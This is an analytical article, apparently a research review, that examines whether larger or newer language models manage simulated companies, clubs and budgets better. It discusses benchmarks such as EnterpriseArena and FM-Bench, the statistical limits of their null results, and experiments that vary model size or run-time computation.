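| Share of months spent on funding requests | 0.76 |
| Share of months spent closing the books | 0.39 |
| Tool calls per month | −0.03 |

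Models that requested funds more often survived more often, while those that looked up more information did no better. Longer survival may partly explain the higher share of requests. A company that goes bankrupt in month 43 never reaches the later months in which Qwen3.5-9B went on requesting funds, so an early failure can lower the share of months spent on requests. Frequent requests were also not enough to ensure survival, since Llama-3-8B spent 17% of its months on them, the highest share of any model, and survived only once. It raised about $6 million per successful request, compared with about $24 million for Qwen3.5-9B.

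The score does measure some of what a good finance chief does. A fragile lender should build up cash while markets are favourable, and the agent has to give up a month's action for each request and wait up to half a year for the money. But the score leaves out dilution, the part of its future value that a real company gives up to new owners when it sells shares. GPT-5.4 wrote that it wanted to avoid dilution, which would often be sensible for a real company but was ruinous in the simulator. A model that has absorbed more of the usual caution about selling shares could therefore score worse here without being a worse allocator.

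The scoring also hides differences among the weaker models. Five of the eleven never survived, so all five score zero. If greater size helped one of them last 50 months instead of 38, it would still count as not surviving and score zero. Statisticians call this a floor effect. The average number of months lasted is less affected and would be a better basis for comparing models that nearly always fail.

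### One company in one economy

Every run follows the same economic path, so a model's five runs differ only because of luck and variation in the model's replies. They show how the model does in this particular history, but no number of runs can show how it would do in others.

The standard error of a model's estimated survival rate, which is the typical size of the error, has two parts:

standard error = √(V_history ÷ H + V_run ÷ (H × R)),

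where H is the number of economic histories, R is the number of runs in each, V_history is the variance in the model's survival rate from one history to another, and V_run is the variance between runs in the same history. In EnterpriseArena, H is 1. Increasing R shrinks the second part and leaves the first untouched.

Suppose that a model survives half the time on average, and that its survival rate varies between histories with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. V_history is then 0.04 and V_run is 0.21. Fifty runs in one history give a standard error of 21 points, while fifty runs spread evenly over ten histories give 9 points. When researchers compare two models, any effect that a history has on both equally cancels out. Effects that differ between the models do not cancel out, such as an early boom that helps a model that tends to raise money at the start.

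EnterpriseArena begins with favourable markets, which suited Qwen3.5-9B's early requests for growth funding. In an economy that began with a downturn, the same requests would have been refused more often, and a more cautious model might have come out ahead. Han and colleagues also note that the first version of the simulator has no funding drought lasting several years and no complete market freeze.

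The two Qwen models rank in the opposite order on tests of other multi-step work. On VITA-Bench, which covers everyday service tasks such as deliveries and travel, the larger model scores 49.7 according to Alibaba Cloud, and the smaller one scores 29.8 according to Qwen. Both scores are the developer's own measurements. If they are accurate, something in EnterpriseArena removes or reverses the larger model's clear advantage. The cause could be the long horizon and scarce resources, which would make the finding important, or it could be a peculiarity of the simulated company, the harness or the scoring. Results from a single simulator cannot show which explanation is right.

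### What the result does rule out

Even a noisy experiment can refute the claim that size guarantees competent management. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has about 671 billion parameters, went bankrupt in all five runs. The four large open models together survived in 2 of 20 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 1% to 32% for their average survival rate. In this harness, large open models available in March 2026 usually bankrupted the company. Doubts about the score formula don't affect this conclusion, because bankruptcy is a failure under any scoring method.

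The finding also matters to anyone choosing a model. A company that picked the largest open model for a task like this one, expecting size to be enough, would probably have done badly. Whether size, age or training caused the poor result makes little difference to that choice.

The revised version strengthens these modest conclusions. Han and colleagues reached the same result with more models and more frameworks, so the original finding doesn't depend on an unlucky selection of eleven models or on a single harness. However, the models still differ in ways other than size, and the results still come from one economic history.

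The claim that larger models do not "reliably" outperform smaller ones can be true even if size helps. If size raised the chance of survival from 15% to 25%, for example, larger models would still lose many individual comparisons to smaller ones, especially with few runs per model.

### "Not shown to help" and "shown not to help"

To show that size does not help, researchers have to rule out any benefit large enough to matter. Finding no significant difference is not enough. Before seeing the results, they should choose a margin, which is the smallest improvement they would care about. Suppose they choose 10 percentage points of survival. They then calculate an interval for the larger model's survival rate minus the smaller model's. If the whole interval lies below 10 points, they can say that size brings no worthwhile benefit in this task. If it includes both 0 and 10 points, the result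 is inconclusive.

An equivalence test can support the stronger claim that two models are practically the same. It uses two one-sided tests to reject the hypotheses that the larger model is better or worse by at least the margin of 10 points. With the usual 5% level for each test, both hypotheses are rejected when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −10 and 10 points.

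The number of runs needed depends heavily on the margin. Each figure in the table is the number needed for an 80% chance of reaching the correct conclusion if both models have a true survival rate of 20%.

| Margin | Runs per model to show no worthwhile benefit | Runs per model to show equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | about 50 | about 70 |
| 10 points | about 200 | about 275 |

Lu and colleagues' runs show that 50 per model is feasible, though they used closed models whose sizes are unknown.

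The Qwen results provide some evidence on this question even with only five runs per model. If the larger model's true survival rate were 60% and the smaller model's 40%, the smaller model would survive at least three more runs than the larger one, as it actually did, only 1.2% of the time. No other pair of rates 20 points apart makes this more likely. If the larger model's advantage were 10 points, the figure would be at most 2.7%. Because this is the most striking of the three same-maker pairs, it is fair to multiply both figures by three, which gives 3.7% and 8%. The data are therefore fairly good evidence that the larger Qwen model does not have a 20-point advantage in this simulator, and weaker evidence against a 10-point one. They are much weaker evidence that the smaller model is better.

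The Meta pair adds little evidence. Llama-3-8B survived in one more run than Llama-3.3-70B, but it would still finish ahead in 17% of such experiments if its true survival rate were 40% and the larger model's were 60%. The evidence against a benefit from size thus comes mostly from one pair of models whose active parameters differ by less than a factor of two.

### A checklist for null results

A null result means that a comparison found no reliable difference. These questions apply to any report that larger models allocate scarce resources no better than smaller ones.

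1. **How many runs did each model have?** A long run counts as one observation of survival, however many decisions it contains.
2. **What difference could the experiment have detected?** If its power against a doubling of the survival rate is only a few per cent, a null result was almost certain from the start.
3. **Which kind of scale varied?** Total parameters, active parameters, training compute and run-time computation can give different orders for the same models.
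4. **What else differed between the models?** Maker, generation, later training and reasoning settings can each hide a benefit of size or imitate one.
5. **How well do simple rules do?** A rule that does nothing gives a floor. A rule that repeats one obvious action shows whether the task needs any judgement.
6. **Did most models fail completely, or nearly all succeed?** Either way, the score has little room to show an improvement.
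7. **How many different situations did the models face?** Repeated runs in one economy cannot replace runs in several.
8. **Did the researchers choose a margin in advance and rule out benefits above it?** Without this step, the most they can claim is that they found no benefit.

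## Experiments that vary only model size or only run-time computation

The models in EnterpriseArena differ in maker, age, training and size, so their results cannot show the effect of size alone. Other researchers have compared several sizes from one model family on the same task, or varied how long a single model could work. Their tasks are simpler than running a company, but their comparisons isolate the effect of size or working time much better.

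### Size when the plan is supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well a model carries out a plan when it doesn't have to make one. They gave the model a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The word supplies the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model only has to repeat one small step correctly.

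The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but larger models in both families completed more turns without a mistake, and the improvement did not seem to shrink as size increased. When it had to answer without written reasoning, even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

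Extra parameters often help a model store more facts, but here they made it more reliable at a task it could already do. Combining several outputs from the same model did not bring the same improvement.

### From accuracy per step to length of task

A short calculation shows why small gains in reliability matter so much. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p. If errors are independent and a single one ruins the task, the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. The horizon H is the number of steps at which this chance has fallen to a chosen success rate s. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

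H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at an 80% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

When accuracy is high, a model's 50% horizon, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success, is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate and so doubles the length of task the model can finish, though the gain would look trivial on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that progress can seem to slow on short tests while models become able to do much longer work.

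The formula assumes constant accuracy, but the paper's experiment shows that accuracy changes. A model with constant accuracy would need to get about 95.5% of turns right to have an even chance of lasting 15 turns. The largest Qwen3 model did better than that on its first turn but still failed sooner, so its accuracy must have dropped.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. When the whole history was correct, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and those with over 200 billion parameters were close to perfect. When the history contained more errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its history contains its own earlier ones. But Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning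 before answering were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one.

The assumption that any error is fatal also fails in allocation tasks. In EnterpriseArena, a company whose funding request is refused loses little more than one month's action. An agent can therefore gain more from noticing its mistakes than from making slightly fewer. For example, if an agent with 99% accuracy per step repairs nine out of ten errors before they do lasting harm, only one step in 1,000 ends the run, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693.

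Steps also differ in importance. In EnterpriseArena, only a few months decided the outcome. If every month were a step and any mistake were fatal, an 80% survival rate over 132 months would require 99.83% accuracy per month. But Qwen3.5-9B usually survived even though most of its funding requests failed.

Errors of judgement also tend to repeat. An agent that wrongly treats selling shares as harmful will avoid it in all 132 months. Its survival depends mainly on whether it settles on a sound policy, and carrying out an unsound one more accurately won't save it.

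### Size and training on a task with a budget

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 on a task closer to resource allocation. In TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency, a customer gives a budget and some preferences. The agent uses six tools to look up transport, accommodation and other details, then submits an itinerary. The itinerary succeeds only if it obeys every common-sense rule, such as not inventing a hotel, and every hard constraint, such as staying within budget.

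All three models first learned to imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model. They then trained on about 1,000 further requests with reinforcement learning, using one of four rewards. The first adds up the partial scores. The second counts only groups of constraints that the plan satisfies in full, plus complete success. The third counts only complete success, and the fourth starts with partial scores and moves to complete success as training goes on. The table gives success rates on 1,000 test requests.

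| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Partial scores | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Groups of constraints | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Complete success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Partial scores, then complete success | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Without training, all three models had success rates of practically zero, so comparing those rates would have shown no benefit from size. This is the same floor effect as in EnterpriseArena. However, the share of individual common-sense checks that the untrained models passed rose with model size, from 30% to 47% to 56%.

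Once trained, the larger model did better under every reward. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters added between 22 and 30 percentage points, far more than the roughly 4 points that chance in the choice of test requests could explain. The choice of reward mattered less. Wu and colleagues conclude that the staged reward suits small models and the simple sum suits the 7-billion-parameter one. The evidence that the staged reward suits small models is thin, since it beat the next best reward by only 1.1 and 1.7 points in the two smaller models. In the largest model it trailed the simple sum by 5.8 points, a clearer difference.

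Training for the task mattered even more than size. The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on at least 30% of requests, whereas Kimi-K2.5, a leading general-purpose model, stayed below 15%. This makes it more plausible that differences in training explain Qwen3.5-9B's lead in EnterpriseArena.

Planning a trip involves competing uses of money, because a customer who pays more for a hotel has less left for the flight. Increasing model size helped most on the part of the test that includes the budget. With the partial-score reward, the share of plans that met every hard constraint rose from 33% with the smallest model to 67% with the largest, while the share that obeyed every common-sense rule rose from 72% to 87%. The hard constraints also cover things like diet, so the improvement isn't only about money.

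But the agent spends nothing until it submits the itinerary. Before then, it can add up the cost, revise the plan or start again without penalty, and prices don't change. The successful attempts used for imitation took only 9.2 tool calls on average. TravelPlanner therefore tests whether an agent can find a combination that fits a budget, not whether it can judge when to hold money back in case something better or worse comes along.

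### More steps and tokens for the same model

Run-time computation is easier to isolate than size because researchers can vary it without changing the model. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues asked models to do many additions in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason at length, did over 100.

*More compute, more capability*, a 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, found large effects from run-time computation on much harder work. The institute gave agents hacking exercises, measured each exercise's length by how long a skilled person would need, and estimated the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the token limit per exercise twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, increased this length about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about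 14. Newer models gained more from a higher limit than older ones did.

The improvement did not extend to HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, where all models stopped improving within their usual token limits. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and may help less when feedback is missing, late or unreliable. The feedback from funding requests in EnterpriseArena is both late and unreliable.

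Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraHorizon*, tested one model, GLM-4.5, in three environments where an agent must discover hidden rules by experiment. In one, five letters on a grid have hidden effects on the agent's score or energy. In another, five rules transform strings of letters, and in the third, the agent breeds imaginary organisms to learn how they inherit traits. The researchers varied the number of experimental steps from 25 to 150 (125 in the breeding task) and ran each setting 32 times.

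Allowing more steps did not reliably improve scores. In the grid, the average score rose to 7.30 out of 100 at 125 steps, then fell to 6.56 at 150. In the breeding task, the lowest step limit gave the best score, and in the string task the score never exceeded 4.08. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the agent failing to organise an overload of information. In support, they report better results with a harness that clears the conversation when it grows too long and has the agent reread its own notes.

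The decline in the grid is weak evidence that additional steps did harm. A correct rule is worth 20 points, so an average difference of 0.74 points over 32 runs amounts to little more than one correct rule in total. It is safer to say that additional steps stopped helping.

A further test varied the number of hidden rules in the grid, with no limit on how long the agent could explore. The share of available points the agent earned fell from 34.4% with one rule to 14.1% with two and 5.6% with five, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that long horizons are the main obstacle. But these percentages match 11 correct rules in 32 runs with one hidden rule, and 9 in 32 runs with every larger number. The agent found about as many rules in each case, and its percentage fell because there were more to find. It is unclear why it found no more when it had more chances, but an agent that stops after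 one discovery could produce the same figures.

In EnterpriseArena, Qwen3.5-9B also used far fewer tool calls than its monthly limit allowed, so raising the limit would have changed nothing. Making more calls isn't enough either, since Gemini 3.5 Flash used many of its calls to repeat checks.

### One long run or several short ones

Researchers can use a fixed amount of computation for one long attempt or for several short ones, from which they keep the best. Comparing the two results shows whether an agent builds on what it has learned or just gets more chances to be lucky.

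*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) had agents speed up the software that trains and runs AI models. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on each of six tasks, it compared one run of 12 or 24 hours with two or four shorter runs that took the same total time. The long run did better in 9 of the 12 comparisons. If neither method were better, a split at least this uneven would happen about 15% of the time, so the count is only suggestive.

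On complete systems, the long run scored higher in all four comparisons, and the best of four short runs averaged 77% of the long run's score. On single operations, such as one type of calculation, the short runs did slightly better on average. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude did so on three. Building on earlier work seems to help most when a task has many interacting parts.

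*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) reports a larger difference. Claude Opus 4.8 had 12 hours for each of 17 demanding tasks, including scientific and programming problems. It averaged 43.0 in one continuous run, and 36.1 when it made six two-hour attempts from scratch and only the best one counted.

A real manager gets only one long run, because picking the best of six attempts requires someone to reset the world five times and then judge the results. A company that has gone bankrupt cannot replay its year. Extra computation is therefore useful for allocation only when it improves a decision before the agent commits to it or helps the agent learn from earlier months.

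Longer runs bring diminishing returns. Averaged over all 134 tasks in *EdgeBench*, scores closely follow the curve

score(t) = S ÷ (1 + (m ÷ t)ᵇ),

where t is the time worked, S is the highest score the model approaches, m is the time it takes to reach half of S, and b sets how steeply the score rises. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between hours 2 and 4, and 4.1 points between hours 4 and 8. Extra time also failed to make up for a weaker model: after two hours Opus 4.8 had 39.0 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 31.0 after twelve. These models differ in much more than size, so the gap shows the value of a better model, not of a larger one.

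The gains behind such averages are uneven. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten models on 71 tasks from *EdgeBench* and a similar collection called AutoLab. The average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 over the measured part of the runs, but the share of models still improving on a typical task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last.

Deciding whether to continue is itself an allocation problem, and Zheng and colleagues solve it with a formula outside the model. At each checkpoint, the program predicts how much the score will rise and subtracts a price for the time:

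net value = predicted gain − price × time.

The rule subtracts the value of the time used from the expected gain in score, once for the next interval and once for all the time left, and continues the run if either result is positive. Suppose the next hour should add 0.2 points and its time is valued at 0.5 points, while the full four hours left should add 3 points and are valued at 2. The next hour alone isn't worthwhile, but the run continues because the larger gain may come later. On recorded runs, the rule saved about a third of the time and lowered the score by 2.4% on AutoLab and 3.3% on EdgeBench. It did not control a live agent in these tests, but the results show that a simple calculation can determine whether to continue a run without any change to the model's ability.

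### When computation is the scarce resource

In the experiments above, the researchers set the limit and the agent had little reason to economise. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents make good use of a limit they can see. The agents answered difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages, with a maximum number of calls to each tool. After every step, one version of the harness showed the agent how many calls it had used and how many were left. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts.

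| Harness | Calls allowed per tool | Searches made | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| Standard | 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| Standard | 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| With budget display | 10 | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

The standard agent made hardly any more searches when the limit rose from 30 to 100. It usually stopped because it judged its answer good enough or was stuck. An agent with the display and ten calls per tool gave about as many correct answers as one without the display and a hundred calls per tool, at roughly two thirds of the cost.

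Liu and colleagues found small improvements, between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points, for all three models on all three sets of questions. Some were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but all nine results went in the same direction. Along with the budget numbers, the harness gave the agent brief advice on how to search when the budget was high or low, so part of the benefit may have come from the advice. Testing a version that showed only the numbers would separate the two effects.

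Each question here had its own search budget. An agent had to choose between following a lead and trying another, but it never had to save searches for later questions.

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) added that kind of competition in *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*. In their USACOArena, an agent has one stock of credits for 12 programming problems of different difficulty. It spends credits on every token it generates, every hint and every test of its code. Time can also use up credits, but the researchers set that charge to zero when comparing models so that slow connections would not affect the results. Harder problems are worth more points, and a solution that fails any test case earns none.

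The best agents averaged about 15 out of a possible 54 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in all four contests by trying many problems, even though many of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-Codex attempted only problems it was likely to solve and came second. In the hardest contest, GPT-5-Codex scored 3.0 and Gemini scored 14.6.

The best of many runs exaggerates what a model can do dependably. Zhou and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer from GPT-5-Codex's 29 points in isolated runs that it can solve hard problems and that its weakness is purely strategic. An agent that solves a hard problem one time in five will occasionally have an excellent run under any spending strategy. A better test would compare its scores under tight and generous credit limits. Scores near 29 under a generous limit would point to poor budgeting, while scores near their usual level would suggest that the agent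 lacks the skill to solve those problems reliably.

The rules also favour Gemini's approach. Penalties for wrong submissions don't count towards the limit that ends the run. Like unspent credits, they only break ties between agents with the same score. An agent should therefore keep trying as long as it has credits, much as EnterpriseArena rewards an agent for repeatedly asking for money. GPT-5-Codex's caution might suit a setting with heavier penalties for wrong answers.

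Credits also complicate comparisons by size, because the arena charges for tokens at each model's market price. An agent running on a more expensive model can therefore afford less reasoning. Larger models usually cost more to run, so a larger model could be better at every problem and still solve fewer within the budget.

### Carrying out a plan and choosing one

In EnterpriseArena's failed runs, Qwen3.5-397B kept up its forecasts but asked for money too late, and GPT-5.4 consistently followed a policy that no longer suited the company's situation. These do not look like mistakes in carrying out a good plan, and greater reliability would have helped neither model. If the companies had failed because of such mistakes, the running-total experiment would lead us to expect larger models to survive more often.

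Lu and colleagues' map of the task nearly supplies the plan in EnterpriseArena, much as Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan for their additions. In the test runs, the agent usually survived with the finished map and never survived without it. Evidently, it could follow a sensible procedure for 132 months but lacked the procedure, or the judgement to arrive at one. The experiment used only one model, so it doesn't show whether a larger model would have needed the map less.

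None of these experiments varies only model size while letting the agent choose between uses of a resource it cannot recover. The running-total task involves no such choice, and in TravelPlanner the agent can reverse every choice until the end. USACOArena has real competition for credits but compares models from different makers. A experiment to fill this gap would run several sizes from one family, such as the Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, in a simulation like the rental shop or EnterpriseArena, with and without a plan. If larger models did better only with the plan, size would be improving execution but not the choice of policy.

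## Newer and stronger models in other management simulations

People who want a better AI manager usually choose a newer version or a more expensive tier, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus instead of its smaller Claude Haiku, rather than comparing parameter counts. Several management simulations compare models in this looser sense of scale. Unlike the experiments that varied only size, these simulations make agents commit money they can't get back. The drawback is that the models differ in age, training and maker as well as tier.

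### Twenty years at a football club

FM-Bench, the football simulation, is the most detailed of these tests. Wang and colleagues put each agent in charge of one club in a league of 16. Every club starts with the same budget of 100 million credits and drafts 25 players from the same pool. For 20 simulated years, the agent trades players, negotiates contracts, picks teams and pays for facilities and youth training. If the board fires the agent or the club becomes insolvent, the agent can restart up to three times, but each restart lowers its score.

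Fifteen language models each played in three worlds, generated from different random seeds, against 15 clubs that a script ran at three levels of skill. For a completed run with positive totals,

score = 18 × ln(1 + honours ÷ 60) + 10 × ln(1 + value added ÷ 40) + 6 × ln(1 + squad value ÷ 80).

A league title is worth 100 honours and a top-four finish is worth 20. Value added is the growth in the club's net worth after inflation, in millions of credits. Because of the logarithms, each repeated success adds fewer points. The first title adds 17.7, the second 8.7 and the third 5.9.

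Four scripted policies provide reference points. The random policy acts arbitrarily and the idle policy does nothing. The heuristic follows sensible rules, such as keeping wages below 60% of revenue and selling players older than 32. The oracle takes the same kinds of action as the agents but can read hidden facts, including each player's true ability and the lowest price a seller would accept.

| Manager | Average score | Standard deviation between worlds | Tokens per run (millions) |
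|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 95.54 | 4.68 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.94 | 5.20 | 24 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.49 | 0.15 | 87 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.66 | 1.20 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.40 | 2.53 | 62 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 83.19 | 12.03 | 73 |
| GLM-5.2 | 83.17 | 0.92 | 58 |
| Grok 4.5 | 81.82 | 9.87 | 191 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 80.66 | 10.38 | 47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.15 | 2.67 | 194 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.06 | 13.45 | 51 |
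| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.75 | 5.03 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.02 | 2.46 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.59 | 11.02 | 154 |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.37 | 12.33 | 74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.90 | 22.73 | 86 |
| Heuristic | 17.05 | 12.34 | – |
| Idle | −0.90 | 1.86 | – |
| Random | −17.21 | 2.45 | – |

Every model reached year 20 in every world, while the three scripts without access to hidden information failed in seven of their nine runs. The weakest model scored more than twice as much as the heuristic. Good scores here therefore require more than a few sensible rules, but nobody has yet shown that this is true of EnterpriseArena.

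Claude Fable 5 reached 95% of the oracle's score, but the logarithms in the score understate the difference between them. If the whole gap of 4.6 points came from value added, the oracle would have created nearly 60% more value than Claude Fable 5.

Six people who had never played before also managed a club, all in the same world, and spent between 1.5 and 10 hours on the game. Two of them completed the 20 years, with scores of 74.64 and 59.95. The other four lost their jobs permanently between years 7 and 13 and scored between −3.78 and 5.39. The best human did about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came 13th of the 15 models. In EnterpriseArena the humans beat every model, but they were finance professionals rather than beginners.

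### Tiers, generations and chance

Wang and colleagues conclude that neither scale, price nor maker predicts how the models rank. They point out that GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's middle tier, finished just above the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the open model Kimi K2.6 beat both. But they list each model's maker and market role, not its parameter count, and ten of the 15 models are closed, so the results can't show whether size matters. The results can still show whether a higher tier or a newer version does better, and the comparison is fairest between models from the same maker.

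The next table shows five such comparisons. Its last column comes from the Arena, a separate run in which all 15 models and the heuristic managed rival clubs in a shared world.

| Comparison | Difference in average score | Standard error | Difference in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 minus Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.2 | 4.2 | +35.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 minus Claude Opus 4.8 | +15.9 | 3.3 | +47.8 |
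| Claude Sonnet 5 minus Claude Haiku 4.5 | +38.9 | 13.4 | +40.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol minus GPT-5.6 Terra | −0.3 | 1.6 | +9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash minus Gemini 3 Flash | −4.5 | 10.0 | −15.6 |

With three worlds per model, a difference must be roughly three to four times its standard error to be significant. Claude Fable 5's leads over Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are both significant. The lead over Sonnet 5 is better evidence for an effect of tier, since both models belong to Anthropic's fifth generation. The lead over Opus 4.8 shows an improvement between versions, since it compares a new flagship with the previous one.

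Claude Haiku 4.5 came last by a wide margin, but it is hard to say why, because it is both the smallest Anthropic tier in the test and the oldest. It was released in 2025, and the other three in 2026. Its scores also varied so much between worlds that even a gap of 39 points isn't quite significant.

The two OpenAI models are practically tied, and their standard error is small, so the flagship is unlikely to have a large advantage against scripted opponents. The difference between the two Google models is far smaller than the uncertainty. A buyer would therefore have gained a lot by paying for Anthropic's top tier and little or nothing by paying for OpenAI's.

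Most of the ranking between the top and the bottom may be chance. Without Claude Haiku 4.5, the variance among the other 14 averages is about 1.8 times what differences between worlds alone would produce, and it would have to be about 2.1 times to be significant. This rough test ignores that all the models played in the same three worlds, so comparing them world by world might separate a few more. But if the order is mostly noise, it will not correlate well with price, size or anything else, even if one of them affects performance.

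Claude Fable 5 also won the Arena, with 76.26 points against 62.47 for the runner-up, Muse Spark 1.1. Model ranks in the Arena and the main test have a correlation of 0.58. Because the Arena is a single run, Wang and colleagues advise treating models within a few points of each other as tied.

### Idle cash, late investment and tokens

Of the habits Wang and colleagues examined, cutting slow investments near the end was the most closely related to the final score. They counted how often each model upgraded facilities or promoted youth players per season, and subtracted the rate for years 2 to 16 from the rate for years 17 to 20. This change had a rank correlation of −0.58 with the final score, so models that cut back more tended to do better. Claude Fable 5 went from 2.4 such actions a season to 0.8. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building in year 19, too late to earn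 the money back.

Idle cash, measured as the club's cash at the end of each season divided by its net worth, had a correlation of −0.50 with the score. The ratio can exceed 100% because net worth counts only 30% of any cash above three times the annual wage bill. It averaged 80% for Claude Fable 5, 134% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 196% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. A club with a more valuable squad has a higher net worth, which raises its score and lowers its cash ratio. Discounting spare cash is also a scoring choice. EnterpriseArena counts all cash in full, so the same cautious manager could do well there and badly here. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest cash ratio, 46%, but came tenth, so low idle cash was not enough for a high rank.

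Models that began renewing players' contracts earlier also tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.45. With 15 models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.52, positive or negative, to be statistically significant, and only the one for late investment is. The researchers tried at least nine measures, so one was more likely to reach significance by chance. But each of the three correlations had the same sign in all three worlds.

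Token use ranged from 24 million to 194 million per run and had a correlation of −0.19 with the score. The 95% interval is about −0.6 to 0.4, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. The amount of reasoning was also left to each model, and a model may use more tokens because it is doing badly. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, in which raising the token limit for the same model had a large benefit.

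### What an early score can predict

In the first of the three worlds, the ranking after five years correlated only weakly (0.19) with the ranking after 20. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after years 5 and 10 but finished 12th, while Claude Fable 5 rose from fifth to first. Wang and colleagues infer that a shorter test would have produced a different order.

The published scores include each model's average over three worlds and its score in the first, which together give its average in the other two. As another check, the table shows how well the ranking at different points in the first world predicts the final ranking there and in the other two.

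| Ranking in the first world after | Correlation with the final ranking in the same world | Correlation with the final ranking in the other two worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 10 years | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| 15 years | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 20 years | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The five-year and 20-year rankings predicted equally well how the models would finish in other worlds, and the ten-year ranking predicted it best. With only 15 models, the 95% interval around 0.63 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so the differences in the last column may be due to chance. But they don't support the idea that a short test misses the skill that matters. More likely, events in the later years of one world changed the models' rankings for reasons that didn't apply in the others.

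Running such a test for ten years in six worlds would probably reveal more about the models than running it for 20 years in three. The exception is the skill of winding down investments before the end, which can be measured only if the agent reaches the end.

### An old battery and a new one

The best evidence that newer models can do worse comes from Back Bay Battery, a business school simulation in which the player runs a battery maker for eight years. Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 21 proprietary and 13 open models on it in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*. At the start, an established technology brings in about 80% of revenue and a new one the rest.

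Each year the agent sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a research budget of up to 3% of forecast revenue among five features of each technology. Around year 4, foreign competition cuts sales of the old battery. The new battery needs several years of steady research before customers want it, and then its sales can grow very quickly. An agent can miss that growth by starting too late, or lose the profits that pay for the research by moving too much money too early. The firm fires an agent if its sales fall 50% short of its forecast in one year, if they stay more than 20% short for over three years, or if it makes a loss three years in a row.

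The exercise is widely used, so models may have read how to win it. When the researchers asked six models about it by name, four described it in detail, so they rewrote the briefing and replaced every distinctive name. After that, none of the six could give useful advice.

Scores rose between GPT-3.5 and a group of lighter models from early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four scored above the average of 249 MBA students. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than both the students and the lighter models. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned high profits but very little from the new battery. In one run, GPT-5 wrote that it would pause all research on the new technology because of the long lead times.

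Allen and McDonald describe this as a decline over time, but release dates explain only part of it. The versions of o3 and o4-mini they used both came out on 16 April 2025, a month before Claude Sonnet 4. They are a heavier and a lighter model of the same age, and the contrast between them resembles the Qwen result in EnterpriseArena, although OpenAI has not published either model's size.

### A test without a stated goal

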